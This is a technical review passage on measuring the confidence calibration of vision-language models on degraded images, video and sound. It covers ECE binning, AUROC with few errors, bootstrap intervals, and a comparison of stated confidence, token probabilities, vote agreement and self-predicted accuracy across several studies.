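Underconfidence on one set of questions can also cancel overconfidence on another. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, models were underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, two question sets where they did well, and grew more overconfident as another task became harder. The average gap over easy and hard questions could therefore be close to zero even if a model was miscalibrated on both. The same can happen when the gap is averaged over clean and severely degraded images.

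This may explain the low ECE that Ferdous reports in *Bigger or Cheaper?* for the stated confidence of the uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model. Its ECE is 0.011, compared with 0.053 for answer probability, but its AUROC is much worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.95. Ferdous concludes that a nearly constant confidence can be well calibrated and useless. Model A's confidence on clean images is another example.

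The low ECE is hard to reconcile with the results on dark photographs, however. The model was right on 60% of the darkest ones. If its stated confidence there was still about 0.90, the ECE for that condition was at least 0.30. That condition alone would add 0.016 to an average over the study's 19 conditions, more than the reported 0.011. The reported figure therefore probably pools all the photographs, so that overconfidence on the dark ones cancels underconfidence on the clear ones within a bin. The point about discrimination still holds, but an ECE of 0.011 would then not mean that the model was well calibrated at each level of damage.

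### How the bins change the result

Wide bins allow the same kind of cancellation. With ten bins, Model B's ECE on clean images is 0.105. With two bins, split at 0.50, all its answers fall in one bin and the ECE drops to 0.015. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binning never raises ECE when it is computed over a whole population of questions. It gives an example in which the true ECE is 0.5 but the ECE computed with two bins is almost zero.

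The estimated calibration error also depends on how researchers draw the bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) describes the two usual schemes, bins of equal width and bins that each hold the same number of answers. According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), equal-width bins typically give lower estimates than bins that adapt to the data. When a model uses only a few distinct confidence values, as Models A and B do, researchers can avoid the choice by giving each value its own bin.

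Narrow bins inflate ECE in small samples. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin of ten answers will rarely match the bin's confidence exactly, and every mismatch adds to ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 100 answers evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE would average about 0.10 by chance. With 1,000 answers, it would average about 0.03.

This chance error can distort a comparison between clean and degraded images. If a perfectly calibrated model gave a confidence of 0.95 to its answers on 100 clean images, its measured ECE would average only about 0.02. If its confidence on the degraded images then spread over ten bins, as it should when some images remain legible and others do not, its measured ECE would rise to about 0.10 even though it was still perfectly calibrated. A model that kept giving the same confidence to every answer would not have this added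 error.

Even without sampling error, ECE can rise for two reasons. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out that calibration error depends both on how often a model uses each level of confidence and on how often it is right at that level. If a model is already overconfident at 0.60 and degradation makes it use 0.60 more often, its ECE will go up even though its accuracy at 0.60 hasn't changed. Plotting accuracy against confidence for each severity level would distinguish the two cases.

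### When almost every answer is right

AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, so it is unreliable when there are few of either. On 100 clean images with 99% accuracy, it depends entirely on where the single wrong answer ranks in confidence. If there are no errors, it is undefined. Ferdous marks such conditions as not applicable, leaves them out of the averages, and notes that they are not evidence of good calibration.

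A confidence interval does not always reveal the problem. Qwen2-VL-2B made one error on about 100 clean photographs, and the study on small models reports an AUROC of 0.92 for its answer probability, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the original answers, with replacement, and recalculates the AUROC for each. With one error, about 37% of those samples contain no error, and the rest contain only copies of the same one. The interval reflects chance variation among the right answers, but not the possibility that a different photograph might have caused the error.

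For stated confidence on rotated photographs, again with one error, the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.50. Ferdous calls the difference between the two kinds of confidence "statistically robust" in four conditions, but at least three of them had only one error. Conditions with more errors provide better evidence. On photographs reduced to very low resolution, with about eight errors, answer probability scored 0.95 (interval 0.88 to 1.00) and stated confidence scored 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70).

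The same problem occurs when a model gives few correct answers. On the darkest photographs in that study, the model was right only 22 times, and the interval for answer probability widened to 0.48 to 0.75. The only real solution is to ask more questions. Researchers need about 3,000 questions to collect 30 errors from a model that is 99% accurate.

Pooling severity levels also yields more errors, but it changes what AUROC measures. Suppose a third model has the same accuracy as Models A and B, but gives 0.90 to every answer on a clean image and 0.50 to every answer on a degraded one. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each level but 0.77 over both levels together, because its confidence separates clean images from degraded ones. That separation helps a user who receives a mixture of good and bad images, but not a clinic whose images are all degraded.

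### What to report at each severity level

Every estimate needs a confidence interval. On 100 degraded images, Model A's calibration shift of +0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly +0.40 to +0.60. The bootstrap works for most of the measures, provided it resamples whole questions. Kang and colleagues average the results from repeats of each random type of damage before resampling the original questions, so that three noisy copies of one picture do not count as three independent observations. For changes between degradation levels, each bootstrap sample has to use the same questions for the clean and degraded results.

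For a rate of 0% or 100%, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, so an exact binomial interval is better. For example, Model A's ten confident errors out of ten on clean images are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. ECE needs a different check because chance pushes it upwards. Researchers can keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, and compute the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get. For a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval and suggests choosing the number of bins to balance bias against variance.

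Missing values also belong in the report. The compressed 2-billion-parameter model in *Bigger or Cheaper?* gave a readable confidence for only 64% of its answers, so any figure for its stated confidence omits more than a third of its answers. Kang and colleagues list unusable outputs by cause, separating refusals from technical failures.

| Figure | 95% interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of right answers, wrong answers, refusals and missing confidences | Not needed | Shows how much data each other figure rests on |
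| Accuracy and mean confidence | Binomial for accuracy, bootstrap for confidence | Lets readers recompute the gap and see which of the two moved |
| Calibration shift | Bootstrap | Gives the direction and size of the average error |
| Change in shift since the clean images | Paired bootstrap | Separates the gap that damage added from the one already there |
| ECE, with the binning rule | Bootstrap, beside the ECE expected by chance | Catches errors that cancel in the calibration shift |
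| Brier score | Bootstrap | Covers calibration and discrimination without any bins |
| AUROC | Bootstrap, if there are enough right and wrong answers | Shows whether confidence can pick out the errors |
| Overconfident error rate, with its threshold | Exact binomial | Shows how many of the errors would arrive without a warning |
| Coverage and risk at a threshold set on clean images | Exact binomial | Shows what deferral would achieve if nobody adjusted it for the damage |

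## Choosing a confidence signal

All of these measures require a confidence score for each answer, which researchers can obtain in several ways. The choice of method can determine the result. With Qwen2-VL-2B on low-resolution photographs, answer probability identified errors that stated confidence missed.

Stated confidence, answer probability and vote agreement all measure confidence in an answer the model has already given. Researchers can also ask a model to predict its accuracy before it answers anything.

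| Signal | Procedure | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number or label with the answer or after it | Text output | Stays near one high value, or is missing |
| Answer probability | Combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Depends on wording and length as well as content |
| Vote agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Text output and random sampling | Treats a repeated mistake as certainty |
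| Predicted accuracy | Show sample questions and ask what share the model would get right | Text output | Too high or too low, and cannot pick out single errors |

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because researchers can ask for a number in the prompt and have a program read it from the reply. Small models don't always supply one. In July 2026, Ferdous tested two open models of about 2 billion parameters, using three prompts on five photographs each. Qwen2-VL-2B answered one prompt with bare numbers such as 100 and another with only the name of a dish, but it always gave both an answer and a confidence when the prompt included a sample reply. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence in only one of fifteen attempts, so Ferdous measured only its answer probability.

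The sample reply that worked for Qwen2-VL-2B contained a confidence of 85. The model's stated confidence then averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every test condition, regardless of image degradation. Ferdous accepts that the prompt may have contributed to this near-constant figure. Repeating the test with 40 in the sample reply would show how much the sample value influenced the model's stated confidence.

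A model's stated confidence can also depend on when it is requested. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, asked three open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters to say whether they were certain when answering questions about clear images. When Qwen2.5-VL gave its answer and its confidence together, it was certain and wrong on 14% of the questions in Dyn-VQA, which requires outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. When it was asked for its confidence in a second turn, after answering, the figure rose to 67%. The figure also rose on a second set of questions but hardly changed on a third. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence of its ability.

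A prompt can also lower confidence. When Ding and colleagues opened the second turn with "I don't think your answer is right", LLaVA-1.5 rejected all of its first-turn answers. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording, and a comparison between clean and degraded images is fair only if the wording is the same for both.

### Answer probability

An answer probability takes almost no extra computation to obtain if the developer makes token probabilities available, but many developers don't. Of the six proprietary models in Kim and Moon's *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), only OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra return them.

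Researchers also have to combine several tokens into one figure. Ferdous takes the ordinary average:

answer probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities. Kim and Moon use the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of the probabilities. Ding and colleagues use perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so it ranks answers by confidence in the same order.

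These formulas can give quite different values. Suppose a model names a dish in three tokens with probabilities of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99. The first token chooses the dish, and the other two only complete its name. The ordinary average is 0.76 and the geometric mean is 0.67, but the product, which is the probability the model gave the whole name, is only 0.29. The two easy tokens raise both averages, and a longer name with more such tokens would raise them further. All three formulas agree when the answer is a single token, such as an option letter.

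Even the probability of the whole name covers only one wording, so it may be low when the model would give the same answer every time but word it differently.

### Vote agreement

Comparing repeated answers avoids much of the problem with wording. Researchers ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero, which lets the model sometimes pick a token other than the most probable one. For multiple-choice questions, they count how often the model picks each letter. For open questions, Ding and colleagues generate a reference answer at temperature 0 and ten more answers at temperature 1.0, then have a small language model judge which of the ten mean the same as the reference.

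This works without token probabilities, but it is expensive. Ten samples for each of MedQ-Deg's 24,894 questions come to almost 250,000 answers per model.

Ding and colleagues compared the three signals by converting each into a judgement of "confident" or "unconfident" and counting how often right answers were labelled "confident" and wrong ones "unconfident". They tested three models on three sets of 500 to 550 questions. The table gives the simple average of the nine results.

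| Signal | Judgements that matched the mark |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as certain or uncertain | 47% |
| Stated confidence, as a number with a fitted threshold | 62% |
| Vote agreement, with a fitted threshold | 66% |
| Answer probability, with a fitted threshold | 69% |

Stated confidence was the weakest signal, but much of its disadvantage came from not having a threshold. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds for the other two signals on held-out questions, which can correct for a model that is confident too often. When they did the same for stated confidence, it trailed answer probability by 7 points instead of 22.

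The scores also depend on how often a model is right. LLaVA-1.5 answered only about 10% of the Dyn-VQA questions correctly, so rejecting all its answers would score 90.0%, slightly higher than the 89.8% that vote agreement scored.

### What MedQ-Deg's confidence measures

In MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues ask each question ten times at temperature 1.0. They then turn the votes into a confidence with entropy, a measure of how widely the votes spread:

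H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

C = 1 − H / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of votes for option i and K is the number of options. C is 1 if all ten votes agree and 0 if they split equally among all the options. For any other split, C does not equal the share of votes for the leading answer.

| Split of ten votes | Leading share | C with four options | C with five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
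| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3–3–2–2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

A 5–5 split gives a higher confidence when a question has five options than when it has four, even though the votes are divided evenly between two answers in both cases. Confidence is also higher for a 7–3 split than for 7–1–1–1, although the leading answer has seven votes in each.

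This makes calibration shift hard to interpret. Suppose that when nine of a model's ten votes agree on a four-option question, the leading answer is right 90% of the time. The vote share, used as a probability, would be perfectly calibrated. Yet the calibration shift is 0.77 − 0.90 = −0.13, which counts as underconfidence. The shift would be zero only if the leading answer were right 77% of the time.

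At the other extreme, suppose noise has wiped out the image and a model picks among four options at random. Ten votes then give an average C of about 0.12, while accuracy is 0.25. The shift is again about −0.13, although the scattered votes correctly reflect random guessing. A calibration shift of zero on this signal therefore does not mean the model is calibrated.

However, the formula probably did not create the overconfidence that Liu and colleagues report. With ten votes and four options, C is never higher than the leading option's vote share, so measuring confidence by vote share would make the calibration shift larger or leave it unchanged. Changes between severity levels are harder to judge because the same loss of agreement lowers C more in a model that starts out unanimous. The first dissenting vote lowers C by 0.23 and the second by only 0.13.

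Ten votes are also a small sample. If a model would choose one option 90% of the time, all ten votes will still agree in about a third of trials, giving a C of 1.00. The sampling error averages out over thousands of questions, but it makes C a coarse measure of confidence in any single answer.

A model can also make the same mistake in all ten samples, and changing the formula would not solve this more basic problem. If sparse-view artefacts make a liver lesion look like healthy tissue, all ten samples start from the same misleading scan, and the temperature varies only the choice of words. Ten answers of "no lesion" then give a confidence of 1.00. Agreement can rise as the image gets worse if the damage pushes the model towards one wrong answer.

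Ding and colleagues tried to reduce such repeated errors by varying the input. On Dyn-VQA, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's judgements that matched the mark rose from 54% to 73% when they added slight noise to the image for each vote, and to 80% when they reworded the question. Letting the other two models vote as well raised it to 82%. For LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, noise and rewording changed the results by less than 4 points, usually for the worse. The original images were all clear. In a degradation study, adding noise for each vote would also change the severity level being measured.

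### Stated confidence and answer probability on damaged photographs

Ferdous compared two of the signals directly by damaging the 100 food photographs in six ways, each at three severity levels: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution. Including the clean photographs, this gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions from the two models.

Ferdous's main conclusion is that answer probability separates small models' correct answers from their wrong ones, but stated confidence does not. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the abstract gives an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for answer probability and typically about 0.50 for stated confidence. The range for answer probability excludes severe low light and glare. Under glare, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91.

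A larger problem is that many of these values rest on very few errors, which cannot be seen from the bootstrap intervals. Six of the 19 conditions had one error, three had two and two had none. In the six with one error, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.39 to 1.00, although average confidence hardly differed between them. The AUROC in each depended on whether the model happened to state slightly higher or lower confidence for the one photograph it got wrong.

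The remaining eight conditions had at least five errors each and are a better test.

| Damage and severity level | Errors (about) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, 2 | 7 | 0.64 (0.49–0.83) | 0.85 (0.72–0.96) |
| Glare, 3 | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| JPEG compression, 3 | 5 | 0.88 (0.50–1.00) | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) |
| Motion blur, 3 | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
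| Reduced resolution, 2 | 5 | 0.60 (0.50–0.84) | 0.97 (0.94–1.00) |
| Reduced resolution, 3 | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Low light, 2 | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Low light, 3 | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

Answer probability did better in seven of the eight conditions. In four (motion blur, both levels of reduced resolution, and moderate low light), the two intervals do not overlap. These conditions support the main conclusion better than the single-error conditions that Ferdous calls statistically robust, though five to eight errors per condition is still very few.

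The exception is severe low light, where Ferdous reduced each photograph to 15% of its brightness and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, while its stated confidence fell by 0.029 and its answer probability by 0.057. The ECE of answer probability rose to 0.606, almost as high as that of stated confidence. Stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than answer probability, but the intervals overlap so much that this is little evidence of a real difference.

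The low AUROC is less serious than the model's failure to lower its confidence to about 0.25. A model that gets 22% of four-option questions right is doing no better than guessing, and no signal can separate lucky guesses from wrong answers.

SmolVLM got 42% of the same dark photographs right (interval 32% to 52%), well above chance, so the photographs still contained information that Qwen2-VL-2B failed to use. SmolVLM's answer probability fell by 0.10 while its accuracy fell by 0.55, and its AUROC was 0.54 (0.42 to 0.66).

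The SmolVLM results also support the main conclusion, but more weakly. The model's answer probability had an AUROC above 0.5 in all 19 conditions, but many of the intervals include 0.5. Under the strongest glare, with about 26 errors, the AUROC was 0.67 (0.55 to 0.78), which suggests that the signal is useful but would still miss many errors. Ferdous gave SmolVLM a shorter prompt that did not ask it to state its confidence, so the prompt may explain part of the difference between the two models.

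The study covers one dataset and one size of model, and does not give models the option to abstain. It compares stated confidence with answer probability only for Qwen2-VL-2B, and a newer or larger model might behave differently.

### Predicting accuracy before answering

Kim and Moon tested newer and larger models, and asked them about whole groups of questions. They gave 27 open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary models the same 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks, and divided the questions into 13 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and judging depth. The proprietary models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main tests, they turned reasoning (the working that many models write out before they answer) off or to its lowest setting wherever a model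 allowed this.

Before a model answered any of these questions, Kim and Moon showed it a one-sentence description of a task and two examples with their images. They then asked it what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. They averaged the replies to three wordings of the prompt and scored 11 of the 13 kinds of question.

Of the 26 open models that followed the required format, 23 overestimated their accuracy. The average prediction was 84%, while actual accuracy was 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. Lowering every model's prediction would therefore improve calibration for most of the open models but worsen it for these two.

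An accurate average prediction can hide large errors on individual tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average score of 86% and got 87%, but its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

Kim and Moon also compared tasks in pairs, checking whether a model gave the lower prediction to the task it was worse at. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in accuracy. The open models identified the harder task 52% of the time, close to chance. Ranking the tasks by the average accuracy of the other open models gave the right answer 94% of the time, because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them. With different example questions in the prompt, the models' own score rose to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%.

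Some of the replies suggest that models' predictions of their own accuracy draw more on general ideas about AI models than on information about the particular model. Three Mistral models often predicted 0%, sometimes with a note that they could not process images. When the prompt asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead, the open models identified which task was harder for them 59% of the time, more often than when they predicted their own accuracy.

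### Predictions about degraded images

To test image conditions, Kim and Moon showed each model three example questions with degraded images and asked it to predict its accuracy on 100 more like them. They lowered the resolution in six steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and applied blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise at five levels each. A separate test used clear photographs with increasing numbers of objects to count. Each level had 100 questions per task, and each degradation used the same questions at every level.

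| Condition | Open models | Predicted a fall of at least 10 points | Predicted a larger fall than occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Occlusion | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 17 |
| More objects to count | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every open model predicted that blur and occlusion would lower its accuracy, and most overestimated the drop. Many predicted that their accuracy would fall to zero, but on multiple-choice questions it fell only to the level of guessing. Part of the error may therefore come from not accounting for lucky guesses. A model that cannot see the answers to four-option questions should still predict about 25% accuracy.

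Counting produced the opposite error. Every open model's accuracy fell more than the model had predicted, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three. Blur is easy to recognise from the examples, but a sharp photograph of 40 objects looks like a good image. The predictions may depend more on how the image looks than on how hard the question is, though Kim and Moon do not test this explanation.

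A confident answer about a blurred image is weak evidence that the model failed to register the blur. Qwen2-VL-2B kept its stated confidence near 0.87 on photographs it could no longer identify, but most open models, when shown blurred examples and asked about their future accuracy, predicted a steep fall. The studies used different models and prompts, so they don't prove that one model would do both.

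The proprietary models predicted their own drops better than the open models did. Kim and Moon's baseline was the average drop of the other open models at each level of degradation. Across blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further from the actual drop than this baseline, while those of the open models were 15 points further.

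Turning on reasoning also helped in the two open models that Kim and Moon retested with it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy under changing image conditions fell from 32.3 to 9.4 points. For Gemma-4-31B, it fell only from 36.9 to 29.3. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but results measured with reasoning off may not hold for the same model with it on.

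### Feedback and training

Kim and Moon then tested whether models can learn their accuracy from past results. They added 15 earlier answers, each marked right or wrong, to the prompt for each task. The average error of the open models' predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. The same answers without marks reduced it only to 19 points, so the models gained mainly from being told which answers were right. Using the share of those answers that were right as the prediction gave an error of 8.7 points.

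Kim and Moon trained three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Training reduced the average overestimate from 13–16 points to at most 2.3, and from 15–33 points to 3–9 on degraded images and crowded scenes. But the trained models correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar tasks they would do better on only 48% to 68% of the time. Choosing the task on which the other models had higher average accuracy gave the right answer at least 94% of the time.

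As a control, they trained each model on a different model's results. This shifted the predictions towards the other model's level, which shows that the corrected level came from the training data. The models learned roughly as much about their particular weaknesses as they did when trained on their own results.

### What answer probability adds

A prediction can be accurate simply because a task is hard for every model. To find out whether a signal contains anything specific to one model, Kim and Moon remove the shared difficulty. For each kind of task a, they take the average accuracy Rₐ of the other open models and fit two straight lines:

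model's accuracy = α + βRₐ + eₐ

model's prediction = α′ + β′Rₐ + dₐ

The remainder eₐ is positive when the model does better on a task than the other models' results suggest, and dₐ is positive when the model predicts a better result for itself than those results suggest. The score is the correlation between the two remainders over the 11 tasks. Predictions that follow only the general difficulty of the tasks score zero.

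GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, reached 76% on finding small details, where other models averaged 66%. Its accuracy remainder was +8 points, but its prediction remainder was −4, so it did not predict this strength. On visual mathematics, both remainders were negative (−5 and −6), so it correctly predicted a weakness. Its score over all 11 tasks was +0.33.

Kim and Moon then had each model answer some questions of each kind without marks, averaged its answer probabilities, and scored them in the same way.

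| Signal | Average of 26 open models | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before answering | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per task | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

The 95% interval for the open models' own predictions is −0.03 to +0.28, which includes zero. The interval for answer probability on five questions per task is +0.18 to +0.34. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the signal does not come only from the questions. Confidence stated right after each answer scored only +0.13. These results agree with Ferdous's finding that answer probability contains information that stated confidence lacks, and they extend it to many more models.

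Answer probability also tracked losses at lower resolution. For the 16 open models that use fewer image tokens for smaller images, it scored +0.23 (interval +0.10 to +0.36). The models' predicted drops scored +0.13, with an interval that includes zero. Kim and Moon did not run this test for blur or noise.

The extra information is real but weak. Kim and Moon simulated a system that passes its hardest kinds of task to a stronger system, and scored each way of ordering the tasks on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Ordering by the open models' predictions scored 0.02, ordering by answer probability scored 0.22 even with all the questions, and ordering by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. Published results for other models are therefore a better starting point for finding which tasks a model is likely to fail.

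These scores also measure something different from AUROC. Kim and Moon average answer probability over many questions to find a model's weak areas, while Ferdous uses it to find individual wrong answers, so a signal could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

### Matching the signal to the measure

To measure whether a model is overconfident, researchers need a signal they can read as a probability. Stated confidence works because researchers prompt the model for a probability. The share of votes for the final answer also works, although it depends on the sampling temperature. Averaged token probabilities and vote entropy are less suitable because part of any gap between them and accuracy comes from how they are calculated. They can still rank answers, so researchers can evaluate them with AUROC and risk-coverage curves.

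A prediction made before answering assigns the same value to every question at a given severity level, so it can't be used for AUROC or a risk-coverage curve within that level. Researchers can compare it with the accuracy at each level, and it is the only one of the four signals available before the model starts on the questions.

A degradation study should collect several signals for the same final answer where the model allows it. If stated confidence comes from one run and votes from another, the two may refer to different answers, one of which may be right and the other wrong. Publishing the individual votes and token probabilities takes little effort and lets other researchers apply a different formula. For example, with the votes from MedQ-Deg, anyone could replace C with the leading share and check how much the reported overconfidence changes.

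## What happens to confidence as accuracy falls

In the studies below, a model's confidence in its answers usually falls by less than its accuracy as the input gets worse. In some models, confidence hardly falls at all, while in others it falls about half as much as it should.

### Overconfidence on intact inputs

Many multimodal models are overconfident even when their inputs are intact. Liu and colleagues report a positive calibration shift on clean medical images for all 40 models in MedQ-Deg. Borszukovszki and colleagues tested three commercial models on clear everyday photographs, and all three were overconfident. Al Nazi and colleagues measured the confidence of eight models on matching video, sound and text. All eight were overconfident, although the gaps between their confidence and accuracy were only 2 to 10 points.

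Those gaps are small partly because the questions were easy. Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model's overconfidence cannot exceed its share of wrong answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 got 3.5% of the intact questions wrong, so its calibration shift of 3.2 points was close to the maximum possible of 3.5.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for how confident a model was when it was wrong. Even if it gave every right answer 100% confidence,

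mean confidence in wrong answers ≥ (mean confidence − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

For Gemini 2.5 on intact inputs, this is 3.2 / 3.5, or about 91%. The model looked well calibrated because it was nearly always right, but it gave almost no warning of its few errors. A model like this becomes badly overconfident as soon as errors become common.

### Photographs with noise, blur and compression

Borszukovszki and colleagues asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state a confidence with each answer. They showed the models each image clean and with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severity levels. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting questions. For the counting questions, they asked for a 95% confidence interval instead of a percentage and compared only accuracy across severity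 levels.

On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly and stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Mean confidence was higher than accuracy for every model at every severity level. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity in all nine combinations of model and degradation type, though only very slightly for blur and compression. Claude 3 Opus had the highest ECE, under noise, and GPT-4V had the lowest overall.

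The three researchers fitted a straight line to the ECE at the six levels, including the clean one, to judge how steady these increases were. They reported R², the share of the variation in ECE that the line explains.

| Damage | R² on easy questions | R² on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.53 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Defocus blur | 0.11 to 0.54 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| JPEG compression | 0.21 to 0.58 | 0.71 to 0.84 |

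If there were no real trend, six independent points would give an R² of about 0.66 or higher only one time in twenty. All nine combinations exceed that value on the hard questions, but only two do on the easy ones (Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro Vision under noise). The hard questions therefore give much better evidence that calibration worsens with severity. R² measures how regular the increase is, not how large, so a high value could accompany a small change.

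The individual data points are imprecise. If a model is right on 80% of 36 questions, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about ±13 percentage points. The models also refused more often on badly damaged images, which left fewer answers at the higher damage levels. ECE tends to be overestimated when there are few answers, so some of its rise may be due to chance. The widening gap between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't have this bias, and it supports the same conclusion.

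### Degraded medical images

MedQ-Deg covers far more questions and newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu and colleagues report that, for every model, calibration shift was positive at every quality level and grew from the clean images to the most degraded ones. They show the values in a chart, but neither their text nor the project's results page, *Benchmark Results*, gives a number for any model.

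The accuracy figures nevertheless limit how much the degradation can have added. Averaged over the 40 models, accuracy across all questions changed as follows.

| Image quality | Mean accuracy | Fall since the clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.5% | – |
| Level 1 | 60.3% | 1.2 points |
| Level 2 | 55.7% | 5.8 points |

At level 2, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on average, so the damage can have added at most that much overconfidence on average, unless confidence rose as the images got worse. The largest fall was 8.6 points, for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the smallest was 3.1 points, for Janus-Pro. Three models were slightly more accurate at level 1 than on clean images. Most of any overconfidence at level 1 must already have been present on clean images, unless it was very small or confidence rose.

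Liu and colleagues' test for the AI Dunning-Kruger Effect is easy to meet. A model shows the effect if

accuracy on clean images > accuracy at level 2, and

calibration shift on clean images ≤ calibration shift at level 2.

The second condition only requires confidence to fall by no more than accuracy does. A model that lost 5.8 points of accuracy and 5.7 points of confidence would meet it, despite adjusting almost perfectly. All 40 models meet the test, so their confidence consistently fell no more than their accuracy, but this doesn't show that they all failed to adjust for the degraded inputs.

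Specialised medical training did not reduce the loss of accuracy. At level 2, accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points in the nine commercial models, 5.8 in the 21 general open models and 5.8 in the ten medical models. Liu and colleagues also report that less accurate models tended to have larger calibration shifts at severe levels. Some of this follows from the formula, which subtracts accuracy from confidence.

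### Video, sound and text that disagree

Contradictory inputs caused much larger falls in accuracy. Al Nazi and colleagues built OMD-Bench around 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, thunder and a ticking clock, each with a video, a sound recording and a written description. People could identify the subject from any one of these about 93% to 95% of the time. To answer each of the 255 questions, a model must recognise the subject and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has.

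They then replaced the video, sound and text with material about other subjects, in every combination, to make eight versions of each question, from fully intact to fully replaced. They made one set with real recordings and another with AI-generated video and sound, for 4,080 test items in total. Each question has five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and an option to abstain.

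Replacing one channel lowered the ten models' average accuracy on the AI-generated set from 90.0% to 81.2%, and replacing two lowered it to 61.6%. Results on the real recordings were almost the same. Accuracy fell most when only the text was wrong, to 70.5%, compared with 83.9% when only the video was wrong and 89.3% when only the sound was wrong. A well-calibrated model should therefore lower its confidence by about 20 points for misleading text and hardly at all for misleading sound.

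Al Nazi and colleagues measured confidence in eight of the models, using answer probability in two forms. For three models, they took the probability of the chosen letter among all the tokens the model could have written. For the other five, they considered only the scores z of the five option letters and took the largest share:

confidence = maxⱼ [exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)]

This second form ignores any probability the model gives to other tokens, so the two forms are not directly comparable, though changes within one model can still be compared. The table shows results for the AI-generated set, with the models answering directly.

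| Model | Accuracy, intact to two replaced | Mean confidence, intact to two replaced | Confidence lost for every 10 points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96.5% to 70.5% | 99.7% to 98.5% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4% to 61.2% | 99.1% to 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 93.7% to 68.1% | 99.0% to 96.2% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 91.0% to 63.8% | 94.9% to 86.8% | 3.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 87.1% to 56.6% | 93.1% to 81.0% | 4.0 |
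| Phi-4 | 85.5% to 57.1% | 91.7% to 80.2% | 4.0 |
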